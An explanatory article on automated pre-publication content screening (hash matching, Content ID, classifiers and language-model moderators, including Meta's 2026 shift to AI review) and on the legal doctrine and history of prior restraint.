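# Pre-publication AI screening and automated prior restraint

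## From takedown to screening before publication

Pre-publication screening means checking a post after a user submits it and before others can see it, then blocking, holding or altering it if necessary. On large platforms, software does most of this work, and it now includes the kind of AI model that runs chatbots. Free-speech law has a much older term, prior restraint, for restricting expression before it takes place or before a final ruling that it is unlawful. Judges in Europe and the United States distrust such restrictions more than they distrust punishment after the fact, and lawyers disagree about what follows if an automated filter counts as one. People who favour screening point to material such as recordings of child abuse, where every viewing does harm that later deletion can't repair. Opponents point to lawful posts that are blocked by mistake without anyone but the author knowing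 they existed.

For years the usual order of events was different. A platform published whatever its users sent and dealt with trouble when somebody complained.

### The path of one video

Suppose a woman films a street protest on her phone and uploads two minutes of it to a video platform. The microphone has picked up a pop song playing in a nearby shop. As soon as the file arrives, the platform can search its title for banned words, compare the file with lists of known forbidden files, and compare the soundtrack with a library of copyrighted music. If it finds a match, it can send her a notice and block the clip before anyone else sees it.

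If nothing matches, the clip stays hidden from viewers while the platform converts it into the formats that different devices need. The platform can run slower checks during this time. A classifier, a model that scores how likely new material is to break a rule, may give the clip a moderately high score because of the shoving in the crowd, and the platform can hold the clip until someone has reviewed it.

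After the clip goes live, the platform can still repeat its checks, for instance if the clip suddenly draws a large audience, and remove it without any complaint. The platform may also receive a complaint, such as a viewer's report, a copyright notice from the record label, or an order from a public authority.

Anything a platform does to a post before it goes live is pre-publication screening, and an automated tool that does this is an upload filter. Removing a post after it is public is a takedown. *The digital prior restraint*, Vargas Penagos's legal study of the EU's rules, defines an upload filter entirely by when it is used. No technology is inherently an upload filter, because a platform can run the same tool on posts that are already public.

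The distinction matters when reading companies' figures. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. An advertisement that thousands of people saw over a week before Meta removed it would count towards that 92% if nobody had reported it. The figure therefore doesn't show how many advertisements were stopped before display, which is what an upload filter does.

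Filters can do more than block uploads. The possible outcomes Vargas Penagos lists include editing, labelling, prioritising and letting a copyright holder earn money from somebody else's upload. The platform could hold the protest clip for review, put a warning screen in front of it, or publish it but leave it out of recommendations, so that almost nobody comes across it. It could also publish the clip as normal and send the advertising income to the owner of the song, an option YouTube offers through its copyright system, Content ID. Some of these measures are milder than others, and their effect also depends on the video. A two-day hold barely affects a cooking video, but it may take away most of the value of protest footage.

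A false positive is a permitted post that the filter blocks, such as the protest clip if a model mistook the protest for a riot. A false negative is a forbidden post that the filter lets through.

### The safe harbour bargain

In the late 1990s, lawmakers based their rules for online platforms on complaints. They worried that a company liable for everything its users posted would either close or inspect everything, so they offered hosts a safe harbour, a rule that shields a platform from liability for users' content if it meets set conditions. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protected hosts from copyright damages provided that, among other things, they took material down promptly after a rights holder's notice. The EU's Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000 covered illegal content of every kind, protecting hosts from liability for content they did not know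 about if they acted quickly once they knew. It also forbade member states to impose a general duty to monitor. Outside copyright, American law went further. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from most liability for users' posts even after a complaint. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's general law on online platforms, adopted in 2022, kept the EU's safe harbour.

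Under this bargain, a host had little legal reason to look for unlawful posts. In Europe it had some reason not to look, because it could lose its legal protection if it found an unlawful post and left it up. The bargain also encouraged hosts to remove posts after a complaint. A host that deleted a lawful post by mistake lost at most one user's goodwill, while a host that kept an unlawful one could lose its protection. This incentive remained when platforms began to act earlier.

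### Why platforms moved earlier

The most obvious reason is volume. Meta says users produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. Even at 200 billion, the low end of that range, and ten seconds per piece, the two services would need roughly three quarters of a million reviewers working eight hours a day, every day of the year. No company would hire that many, so any check that covers everything before display has to be automatic, and human reviewers can see only the small part that software or users refer to them.

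Human review is expensive even for that small part, and it is hard on reviewers, who spend their shifts looking at the worst things people post. The pandemic then sped up automation. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, recall that a month into the pandemic many platforms were rapidly adopting automated moderation.

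Short legal deadlines also encourage platforms to screen material before publication. The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content gives a platform one hour to remove material after an authority orders it to. This deadline does not require screening, but a platform that never publishes a video will not receive an order to remove it. The legal scholar María Barral Martínez, whom Vargas Penagos cites, calls filtering tools "a de facto must" for companies that want to avoid liability, especially where the time for removal is short.

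Re-uploads are probably the strongest reason for screening before publication, because a takedown removes one copy and anyone who saved the file can post it again. After a gunman livestreamed the murder of worshippers at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook announced that it had removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, more than 1.2 million of them blocked at upload. No complaint procedure could have kept up with that volume. The remaining copies, up to 300,000, got past the filter even though Facebook knew exactly which video it was looking for.

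### Illegal content and content that breaks the terms

The safe harbour concerns illegal content, meaning content that breaks some state's law. Platforms also enforce their own terms, which users accept when they open an account and which forbid much legal content. Instagram, for example, prohibits nudity between adults, which is lawful in most of Europe. Images of child abuse violate both the law and the platforms' terms. Some posts break a national law without breaking the platform's terms.

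The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) obliges platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict their content, and to send a copy to the European Commission's public database. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof, Goanta and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, analysed 131 million of these statements from November 2023 and found that platforms relied on their own terms rather than any law in 99.8% of them.

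More than 0.2% of the restricted posts may have been illegal, since the platform chooses which ground to log. Citing its terms is easier, as they usually forbid what the law forbids and the company need not take a position on a particular country's criminal code. The sample also covers only one month early in the database's life, and it includes restrictions imposed after publication as well as before. Still, it is good evidence that platforms write most of the rules in practice, because almost every restriction that European users met that month was formally based on a private contract.

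Governments also influence these systems in other ways. Meta separately counts content that it restricts under local law even though the content does not break the company's own standards. It restricted over 27 million such items worldwide in the second half of 2025, down from over 35 million in the first half. Meta says a few countries require it to restrict content automatically and at scale, and it attributes the fall to fewer automated blocks in Indonesia. These global totals are not directly comparable with the European share, but they show that companies can also use software to carry out state demands on a very large scale.

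### What platforms disclose about screening

Platforms describe their screening, though unevenly, in the transparency reports that EU law requires. Vargas Penagos compared several. TikTok's report for July to December 2024 has the broadest description. Automated technology reviews uploads first, to find content that violates any of the company's policies, not only those on the most serious crimes, "before it is viewed or shared by other people on the platform". X's October 2024 report describes a narrower scan of uploads against hashes (short digital codes) of known child abuse images. Google reported in February 2025 that it uses hashes against child abuse images and terrorist content, and Content ID against copyright infringement.

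Meta, unusually, did not mention upload filtering in its October 2024 DSA reports for Facebook and Instagram. It disclosed its filtering of terrorist content in a separate report required by the terrorist content regulation. The company had already described the practice publicly. In a 2017 post titled *Hard Questions: How We Counter Terrorism*, Facebook explained that it compared uploads with known terrorist photos and videos, and that in many cases such material "never reaches the platform".

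Most upload filtering is more routine than that. According to Vargas Penagos, filters tend to target spam, phishing and scams, which few people would defend as speech.

### Meta's move to language models in 2026

Until recently, software sorted content and people made many of the harder decisions. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* describes thousands of contractors around the world reviewing content flagged by Meta's AI systems and users. In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems for enforcement and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), the new tools are built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

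According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), an AI system takes over from existing methods only after it has consistently outperformed them in testing. The rules stay the same, users can still appeal, and people still make the most serious decisions, such as reports to the police and final rulings on appeals over disabled accounts. The new systems work in languages that 98% of people online speak, while the old ones covered about 80 languages.

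The change seems to have come faster than "the next few years". According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a June report in the Financial Times, language models had already replaced half of all human review requests, and Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* places the first half of that change in 2025. If that is right, the change was already well under way when Meta announced it in March. The 90% is a share of review tasks for some kinds of content, not of jobs, although the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, suggests otherwise.

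Meta's motives are disputed. Sources told the Financial Times that the company wants to save billions of dollars to help pay for its AI investments. Meta denies this and says its reason is quality, citing tests in which the models made 13% fewer errors than people. heise online reports that the models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Once people make far fewer of those decisions, the models may lack new examples to learn from as slang and politics change.

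It is unclear from these accounts when the new models act on a post, and much of the work they have taken over concerns posts that are already public. The change still matters for screening before publication, because platforms could previously hold only as many posts as their reviewers could get through. Language models remove most of that limit, so platforms can hold more posts for a second review, which another machine may carry out.

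The staff cuts are better documented than their causes. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that Telus, a contractor that moderated content for Meta in Barcelona, laid off 2,062 workers in 2025 after its contract ended, and that a union is now asking a court to cancel the redundancies. Meta then cut about 8,000 of its own jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce, on 20 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, which does not count moderation jobs separately. Heer's *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (2026) quotes a November report by Aisha Down of The Guardian, in which one employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

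TikTok is going the same way. Israel (2026) reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that the company announced plans on 1 July to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40% of its staff there, mainly in the department responsible for moderation and safety. Those at risk include the people who write the rules and specialists in particular languages and markets. TikTok had already dismissed 300 moderators in London in August 2025, within weeks of cutting similar teams in the Netherlands and Germany.

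Opinion on replacing human reviewers with AI is mixed. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues write as co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. They see real gains if the systems perform as promised: fewer wrongful removals, better moderation in languages that Meta has served badly, and relief for the people who now look at the most disturbing material. But they worry that language models will in effect decide which speech stays up, without human rights necessarily being central to how the models work. Some of Meta's own staff are blunter. One complained to The Guardian that the company was trying to "gut" the human reviewers who make the nuanced decisions, and added, "Of course there are going to be mistakes" (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

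## How filters decide what to block

Platforms use three kinds of upload filter. Hash matching and fingerprinting check whether an upload is the same as something on a list. Classifiers estimate how closely a post resembles posts that people have labelled as bad. Language models, the newest kind, judge whether a post breaks a rule as written. None of them can establish everything a careful editor would ask about, such as who gave permission for the music or why somebody is showing the picture.

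A small news site might upload a four-minute report about an extremist group. Twenty seconds of it come from the group's propaganda video, which has a copyrighted song in the background. The presenter explains what the clip is and condemns the group.

### Hash matching

Hash matching looks up a file's hash in a list of hashes of known banned files. With an exact (cryptographic) hash, the result is almost never wrong, because the same file always gives the same hash and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. Exact hashes are also easy to evade, since trimming a second off a video changes its hash.

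Perceptual hashes avoid this problem by giving similar pictures similar codes. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simplified example. The software converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it, divides it into a grid of 25 squares, and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for each that is darker. Row by row, the example picture becomes 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. If somebody reposts it with a white logo in the top right-hand corner, the first row changes to 01001 and the other rows stay the same, so the two codes differ in one place out of 25. The number of differing places is called the Hamming distance, and the filter reports a match when this distance is within a limit the platform chooses.

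If an unrelated picture's code were random, it would differ from the original's in about 12 places. Even so, a limit of three would produce false matches on a long list. Of the 33.6 million possible 25-bit codes, 2,626 lie within three places of any given code, so a random code has roughly a 1 in 12,800 chance of matching a particular entry. On a list of 400,000 entries, it would match about 30. Real systems use longer codes, of 64 bits or more, which makes such accidental matches very rare. Some still happen because real pictures are not random, and Ofcom shows two unedited photographs that look nothing alike but share a hash. PDQ, a hash function that Meta released publicly in 2019, also gives each picture a quality score, so that platforms can treat matches on pictures that are mostly one flat colour with caution.

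A stricter limit produces fewer false positives but lets more altered copies through. Small logos, format changes and slight losses of quality rarely defeat a perceptual hash, but deliberate editing can. Such editing probably explains how some copies of the Christchurch video got past Facebook. The hash also measures how similar two pictures look, not whether they show the same object. Ofcom explains that two near-identical photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

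For video, software such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA takes still frames and hashes each one. An exact hash of the whole news report matches nothing, since nobody has uploaded that file before, but the frames in the twenty-second clip will match the propaganda video if that video is on the list. The comparison doesn't include the presenter's words before and after the clip. If the editor shrinks the clip into a corner of the studio screen, the match may fail, although the report's purpose and news value are unchanged.

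### Who fills the lists

For child abuse images, the lists come from specialist sources, including the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, and the International Child Sexual Exploitation database. Possessing the images is a crime, so outsiders can't check the entries against the originals. Ofcom warns that it may be impossible to confirm that nobody added a file by mistake or in bad faith. The category itself is unusually clear, though. In *The impact of algorithms for online content filtering or moderation*, a study for the European Parliament, Sartor and Loreggia (2020) contrast it with hate speech, where people often disagree about what belongs.

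Another list, StopNCII, holds hashes of intimate images that victims supply. A nude photograph looks the same whether or not the person in it agreed to its publication, so the filter relies solely on the victim's report.

Technology companies fill the main terrorism list themselves and share it through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that had 39 members at the end of 2025. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) puts the database at about 2.4 million hashes for some 408,000 distinct items, including 79,000 videos. The database accepts both exact and perceptual hashes. Material can qualify if its maker is on the United Nations sanctions list, if it shows a listed type of behaviour such as recruitment, or if an attacker recorded it during an attack for which GIFCT opened an incident. The Christchurch attack accounts for 90,772 hashes, presumably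 because people kept altering the footage.

GIFCT says that a platform that finds a match sends the content to a human reviewer and then applies its own policy, rather than removing the content automatically, though each member decides how to use the database. The entries themselves get much less checking. Members can record whether they agree with a hash's labels, but by the end of 2025 only about 2% of hashes had any feedback, nearly all of it favourable. Some members delete their hashes once they no longer hold the original file. If a member keeps such a hash, it becomes hard for anyone to verify.

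About three-quarters of the hashes with a behavioural label are classed as glorification of terrorist acts. Whether content counts as glorification depends on its purpose, which a hash does not record. If a news report includes twenty seconds of a propaganda video, those frames produce practically the same hashes in both, though only the propaganda video glorifies terrorism.

### Content ID and the police officer's song

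Copyright holders use fingerprints to find short extracts inside longer uploads. A fingerprint records features of a work that survive most changes of format, such as the frequencies in a song or the movement in a film. The best-known system, YouTube's Content ID, is open only to owners of exclusive rights to a substantial body of material that users often upload, so a musician with a few songs can't normally use it directly.

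An approved copyright owner sends YouTube a reference copy of each work and chooses whether to block matching videos, run advertisements on them, or just collect viewing figures. When somebody uploads a video, Content ID compares it with the references. If it finds a match, it creates a claim and applies the owner's choice before publication. The result can differ from country to country. YouTube's *Upload and match policies* explains that owners can also set how much must match, as a length or a percentage, and whether the sound, the pictures or both must match. Owners can have a person check doubtful cases. The sample rule in YouTube's *Route claims for manual review* sends a claim to a person when less than half of the uploaded video matches.

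Twenty seconds is about 8% of the four-minute news report. A record label that claims only videos with a match of more than 10% would leave the report alone. If the label's minimum is ten seconds, Content ID makes a claim, and the label's settings determine what happens next. The most common choice for music is advertising, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*. In that case, the report goes out and the label earns money from it. If the label has chosen to block, nobody sees the report. Content ID cannot determine whether the news site holds a licence or whether the law lets it quote the song without one. Sometimes the match itself is absurd. Sartor and Loreggia describe a musician who posted ten hours of continuous white noise and received five copyright claims that referred to recordings of white noise for sleep therapy.

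People have tried to exploit this weakness. On 29 June 2021, members of the Anti Police-Terror Project, which campaigns for police reform, were outside a courthouse in Oakland, California, supporting the family of a man whom a police officer had killed. Sheriff's deputies asked them to take down some banners. When one deputy, Sergeant David Shelby, noticed a woman filming, he played Taylor Swift's "Blank Space" on his phone. He told her that she could record as much as she liked, adding, "I just know it can't be posted to YouTube." The Los Angeles Times' *Alameda County deputy blares Taylor Swift song during encounter with protesters* (2021) reports that the video went up on Twitter and YouTube anyway and had more than 780,000 Twitter views by that Friday. The sheriff's office opened an internal investigation and began writing a policy to forbid the tactic. In February of the same year, a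 Beverly Hills police officer had played a song by the band Sublime while an activist who regularly livestreams his encounters with the police was filming him.

Shelby's trick failed and the publicity made it backfire, but a similar attempt would have a better chance under YouTube's current rules. Since October 2024, YouTube has treated new vertical videos of one to three minutes as Shorts, and it blocks any Short of that length that has an active Content ID claim, even if the song's owner only wanted advertising income. People typically film vertical clips of a minute or two on their phones. The woman who recorded two minutes of a street protest with a pop song in the background would run into this rule if she held her phone upright. She could dispute the claim, or publish the clip with the song muted. If muting only the song didn't work, she would have to mute all the sound, including anything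 the police said.

### Classifiers

A matching filter cannot block a video that nobody has listed, such as a new propaganda film. Classifiers are meant to catch new material. People first label a large set of posts as, for example, extremist or harmless. The software, usually a neural network, predicts a label for each post, and after a wrong prediction the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network. After enough rounds, the network can score posts that were not in the training set.

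The platform then chooses a threshold, the score above which the filter acts. It might block everything above 0.95 and hold everything between 0.8 and 0.95 for review. Sartor and Loreggia point out that, for a classifier of a given quality, blocking more forbidden material usually means blocking more permitted material too. The number of mistakes also depends on the base rate, the share of posts that break the rule.

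A classifier scores content by its resemblance to examples that people have labelled, so biases and gaps in the labelling carry over into the scores. Automated systems have removed a picture of Copenhagen's Little Mermaid statue for nudity and banned a photograph of Bologna's statue of Neptune as sexually explicit. The weaknesses are more serious with text. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reviews research which found that toxicity classifiers can give disproportionate scores to dialect and to posts that mention a group's identity, and that they struggle with posts that quote abuse to answer it. Irony causes the same problem, because a parody of a bigot uses the words a bigot would use.

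Purpose is even harder to judge from images. Sartor and Loreggia compare the Christchurch attacker's livestream, which neither software nor moderators stopped before it appeared online, with thousands of videos of atrocities in Syria that YouTube removed, some of which could have been evidence of war crimes. The images were very similar, but the gunman was promoting a massacre, while the Syrian videos documented crimes.

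The news report has the same problem. Its twenty seconds of rifles, masks and flags look like the extremist examples in the training set, while the rest shows a presenter at a desk. If the classifier scores it 0.87, a platform that holds everything above 0.8 will keep it for a reviewer, perhaps until the story is old, while a platform with a threshold of 0.9 will publish it at once. The news site cannot know which threshold applies.

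Classifiers are also slow to adapt when the rules change. A platform that redefines hate speech may need people to label new examples and engineers to retrain the classifier. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), the retirement of Perspective API, a widely used tool for moderating comments, is part of a wider move to language models that take a written definition as input.

### Language models that read the policy

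A language model can judge a post without special training on the platform's rule, because the rule is part of its input. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual recipe. The platform joins an instruction, the policy and the post into one prompt, and the system takes the probability that the model assigns to the answer "violation":

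p = P(violation | instruction, policy, post)

The platform can set a threshold on p just as it would on a classifier's score. The sample prompt also includes the account's name, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts, so the answer can depend on who is posting as well as what they post. Some models also return an explanation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, labels content according to a developer's written policy and gives its reasoning, as Neumann and Turk (2026) describe in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*.

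The main advantage is that a platform can change its rule by editing a document. The model can also apply exceptions, such as one for news reporting, that a classifier can learn only indirectly from examples. The policy it has to apply can be long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the policy of Bluesky, a social network similar to X, and about 26,000 in Meta's.

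Whether a post breaks a written rule is a different question from whether it ought to appear. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model for labelling posts, points out that companies largely forbid their frontline reviewers to use discretion and write the policies for them as black-and-white codes. A model that follows such a code faithfully will be as crude as the code. Where the code is vague, the model has to fill the gap. *Policy Over Purpose* raises the case of slurs that members of the insulted group have reclaimed for use among themselves, which a policy might not mention. Neumann and Turk add that a policy in a prompt can't fully control what the model does.

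Cost is the other difficulty, particularly at upload speed. Majumdar and colleagues ran Gemma 4, a downloadable model from Google, on posts with text and images. With Bluesky's full policy in the prompt, it processed about 49 posts a minute. To keep up with even 200 billion items a quarter, Meta would need about 31,000 copies of the model running continuously. A commercial model would cost far more. Google's Gemini 3.5 cost up to $49 for 4,000 posts, or about $2.5 billion a quarter for 200 billion. Meta could negotiate a better price or run its own model, and chips keep getting cheaper. Still, most posts are harmless, so it makes more sense to run hash matching and a classifier on everything and use the language model only for uncertain cases.

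### Accuracy, consistency and language

Majumdar and colleagues built the most useful public test for this purpose, because it uses real posts and compares the models with a system that a platform runs. They collected four groups of 1,000 Bluesky posts. Two of the researchers independently judged every post under Bluesky's rules, and a third settled disagreements. The first group was a random sample, and 2.7% of its posts broke the rules. The table shows how well four models available in mid-2026 did on this group with the full policy in the prompt. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that were flagged.

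| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% |

The best model found about two-thirds of the rule-breaking posts, while Bluesky's mix of software and human moderators found just over one in ten. But almost half of the posts the model flagged were permitted, whereas Bluesky's system flagged no permitted posts. The model is clearly better for finding posts that a person will then review. I would not call it better for blocking posts before anyone sees them without knowing how many of its false positives a reviewer would catch. The sample had fewer than thirty rule-breaking posts, so a handful of different decisions would shift these figures noticeably.

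When the prompt contained only the names and short descriptions of the forbidden categories, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number flagged. Including past decisions instead of detailed rules worked about as well for the best models, but Gemma 4 processed only about ten posts a minute that way.

Another group contained 1,000 posts from verified organisations, including news media, universities and governments. None of the four models flagged any of them when given the full policy. Llama Guard, a model Meta built to screen chatbot conversations, flagged 15% under its own rules and 4% under Bluesky's. A general model with a good policy therefore seems a safer choice than a ready-made safety model. However, ordinary posts from news organisations are an easier test than footage of an extremist group, and the study didn't cover video or sound.

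Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually gave a post the same label, and each model kept 95% to 96% of its decisions when the researchers varied the amount of detail in the policy. When the models disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. The disagreements were often over whether a post was rude or acceptable, and two of the researchers agreed on which model had made the better decision in only 40% of those cases. A platform that switches from one model to another could therefore change what its users may say without changing its policy.

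If a model's confidence showed when it was likely to be wrong, a platform could send only those posts to people. Mazzoni and Failla tested this with two models that read written rules but return a choice and a probability instead of text. They measured how many decisions a platform could automate by accepting only those with a confidence of at least 0.8, and how accurate those decisions were. In several settings, one model's confidence was useful for choosing which decisions to automate, though it did not consistently match the model's accuracy. The other model's confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes.

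A language model should handle the news report better than either older kind of filter. Given a transcript and some frames, it can connect the presenter's condemnation with the clip and apply an exception for news, if the policy has one. If the policy simply forbids footage from the group, blocking the report is correct under the rule. The model still can't determine from the upload whether the news site has a licence for the song. It also can't reliably establish that the condemnation is sincere, because a sympathiser could add a stern introduction in order to spread the video.

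All this assumes that the presenter speaks a language the model handles well. Newer moderation models nominally cover many languages (17 for PolyGuard, 119 for Qwen3Guard). *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that their training data rely heavily on machine-translated English examples, and cites a test in 28 languages in which models had difficulty with harm that depends on context. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds detection less mature for dialects, languages with little training data and posts that mix languages. Meta's figure of 98% of people online therefore describes how many people its systems can reach, but gives little indication of how well they work for each person.

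Larger models do not always make better filters. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which covers the mixture of languages people write in Singapore, reports that an earlier version of its small multilingual classifier could outperform systems based on language models on local posts. If a news site showed propaganda in a report broadcast in such a mixture, a filter would be most likely to misread the presenter's commentary, which is the only part that distinguishes the report from the propaganda.

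## What prior restraint is and why the law distrusts it

Prior restraint is government action that stops a publication in advance. In *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955), the Yale law professor Emerson contrasted it with subsequent punishment, under which the speaker can publish and the state may impose a penalty afterwards. The distinction concerns the method of control, so a state allowed to prosecute a publisher for an obscene book may still have no right to see the manuscript before printing.

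Prior restraint has two classic forms. Under licensing, an official must approve a work before anyone may publish it. Under an injunction, a court orders a particular person not to publish. Both are acts of the state, whereas a company may run an upload filter voluntarily.

### Licensing before printing

Pope Alexander VI forbade unlicensed printing in 1501, and for almost two centuries the English Crown and Parliament controlled printing through a series of decrees. Under the Licensing Act of 1662, every work needed a licence from a state or church official and an entry in the register of the Stationers' Company, which held the printing monopoly. The Act also limited the number of master printers to twenty and let officials search any house except a peer's for suspect books.

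The poet John Milton had attacked an earlier version of this system in *Areopagitica* (1644), which he published without a licence. He argued, among other things, that capable people won't keep doing a job as tedious as reading books they didn't choose all day, so the licensers will end up "ignorant, imperious, and remiss", or corrupt. But he was content for the state to burn a harmful book after it was published, and he did not extend his tolerance to Catholic writing.

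Licensing ended half a century later for more mundane reasons. In 1695 the House of Commons refused to renew the Act. Emerson quotes the historian Macaulay's account, in which the Commons objected to fees, trade restrictions and searches of people's homes but did not discuss whether unlicensed printing was good for society. Prosecutions for blasphemy and seditious libel (roughly, bringing the government into contempt) then became more frequent and more severe.

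The jurist William Blackstone turned the result into a principle in the 1760s, writing that liberty of the press consists in "laying no previous restraints upon publications" and that anyone who publishes something unlawful "must take the consequences of his own temerity". By that definition, a country could jail editors for insulting a minister and still have a free press, as long as it didn't stop them from publishing the insult. Some Americans argued that the First Amendment, the guarantee of free speech and a free press added to the US Constitution in 1791, meant no more than this. In the twentieth century, the Supreme Court settled on a broader reading that also limits punishment after publication.

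### Court orders against publication

The Saturday Press, a Minneapolis weekly, put out nine issues in the autumn of 1927. Its publishers, Jay Near and Howard Guilford, accused the police chief of taking part in graft and claimed that a Jewish gangster ran the city's gambling, mixing these charges with a good deal of antisemitic abuse. A 1925 Minnesota law let judges suppress, as a public nuisance, any newspaper that regularly printed "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" material. The county attorney, whom the paper had also attacked, sued under this law, and the court permanently barred the two men from publishing such material. If they disobeyed, a judge could, without a jury, jail them for up to a year for contempt of court.

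Near appealed, and in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the U.S. Supreme Court used the idea of prior restraint to strike down a statute for the first time. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for five of the nine Justices, looked at how the law worked in practice. The publisher had to prove that his charges were true and printed with good motives, while the state did not have to prove that any article was false. Once under an order, he would have to satisfy a judge about any new attack on officials. Hughes called this "the essence of censorship". Officials who felt wronged could still sue for libel.

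Justice Pierce Butler, writing for the four dissenters, thought the comparison with licensing was far-fetched because no official had read the paper before it appeared, and the order came only after nine issues that Near conceded were defamatory. Emerson, who approved of the decision, admitted that Butler had a good case in theory, since Near would be punished only if he published again and broke the order. But a publisher facing jail under so vague an order would have to clear every doubtful article with the judge first, which would make the judge a censor.

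Hughes allowed exceptions. A government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime, and it could act in advance against obscenity and incitement to violence. He explained little about why these cases differed from scandal. Meyerson (2001), in *Rewriting Near v. Minnesota*, also complains that the opinion never defined prior restraint or explained why an injunction counted as one. Despite the victory, The Saturday Press was bankrupt by the time the case ended, according to *State Governments Cannot Exercise Prior Restraint*.

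The best-known test came forty years later. In June 1971 The New York Times and The Washington Post began publishing extracts from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam, and the government obtained temporary orders to stop them. The U.S. Supreme Court (1971) ruled for the newspapers seventeen days after the first article. In a short joint opinion, the Court repeated from an earlier case that any system of prior restraint comes to it "bearing a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity", and held that the government had not overcome that presumption.

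Each of the nine Justices then wrote separately. Hugo Black and William Douglas thought that no court could ever order a newspaper not to print news. William Brennan would have allowed an order only on proof that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea. Potter Stewart and Byron White believed that publishing some of the documents would harm the country, but voted for the newspapers because the government had not shown that the damage would be certain, immediate and irreparable. White added that he would have "no difficulty in sustaining convictions" for publishing secrets, even on facts that would not justify an injunction. Vargas Penagos recalls that the three dissenters objected to having less than a week to decide such difficult questions.

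### Why a ban in advance might be worse

Alexander Bickel, the Yale professor who argued the case for The New York Times, later said that a threat of punishment chills speech, while a prior restraint freezes it. Chief Justice Warren Burger adopted the contrast in Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart (1976), where a judge had limited what journalists could report about a murder suspect before trial. An editor who fears prosecution can still publish the story and defend it in court, but obeying a prior restraint stops publication immediately.

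The contrast between prior restraint and criminal punishment is slightly overstated. An injunction stops one publisher, but others may print the same material, as several newspapers did in 1971, while a harsh criminal law discourages everybody. Emerson conceded that ruthless punishment could silence more people than licensing. His conclusion that prior restraint does more damage applied to open societies, where prosecutors rarely enforce speech laws fully.

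The first of his other reasons is that licensing puts the burden of acting on the speaker, who must apply, wait and, if refused, appeal. To punish a speaker after publication, a prosecutor must find the money and staff for a case and persuade a court. Speakers who would have published if left alone may not bother to apply for a license. This argument fits injunctions badly, because the government has to sue for an injunction, as the county attorney did in Minneapolis. It is not overwhelming against licensing either, since defending a prosecution costs far more than filling in an application.

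Delay is a more serious problem for news. Emerson points out that a work may be obsolete by the time its author wins permission to release it. A novel or a feature film can usually wait a few weeks. Douglas noted that nothing in the Pentagon Papers was more recent than 1968, so as history they could have waited another month, but they were relevant to that summer's debate over the war. Courts can speed up their review, although the dissenters in 1971 complained that haste made careful judgment harder.

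A censor also has to judge in the abstract, as Vincent Blasi stressed in *Toward a Theory of Prior Restraint* (1981). Nobody knows before publication whether an article will start a riot, ruin a reputation or pass unnoticed. Officials tend to imagine the worst, while a jury judging after publication can see what happened. The Pentagon Papers support Blasi's point. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication.

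Some harms, though, are complete as soon as the words are published. The legal scholar John Calvin Jeffries, quoted in Duncan (2008), observes that the harm from revealing a state secret comes almost entirely from its first publication. If a newspaper is about to print a submarine's position, waiting to see the effect defeats the purpose of a secrecy rule. Hindsight can also bias a jury, which may blame an article too readily if it knows a riot followed.

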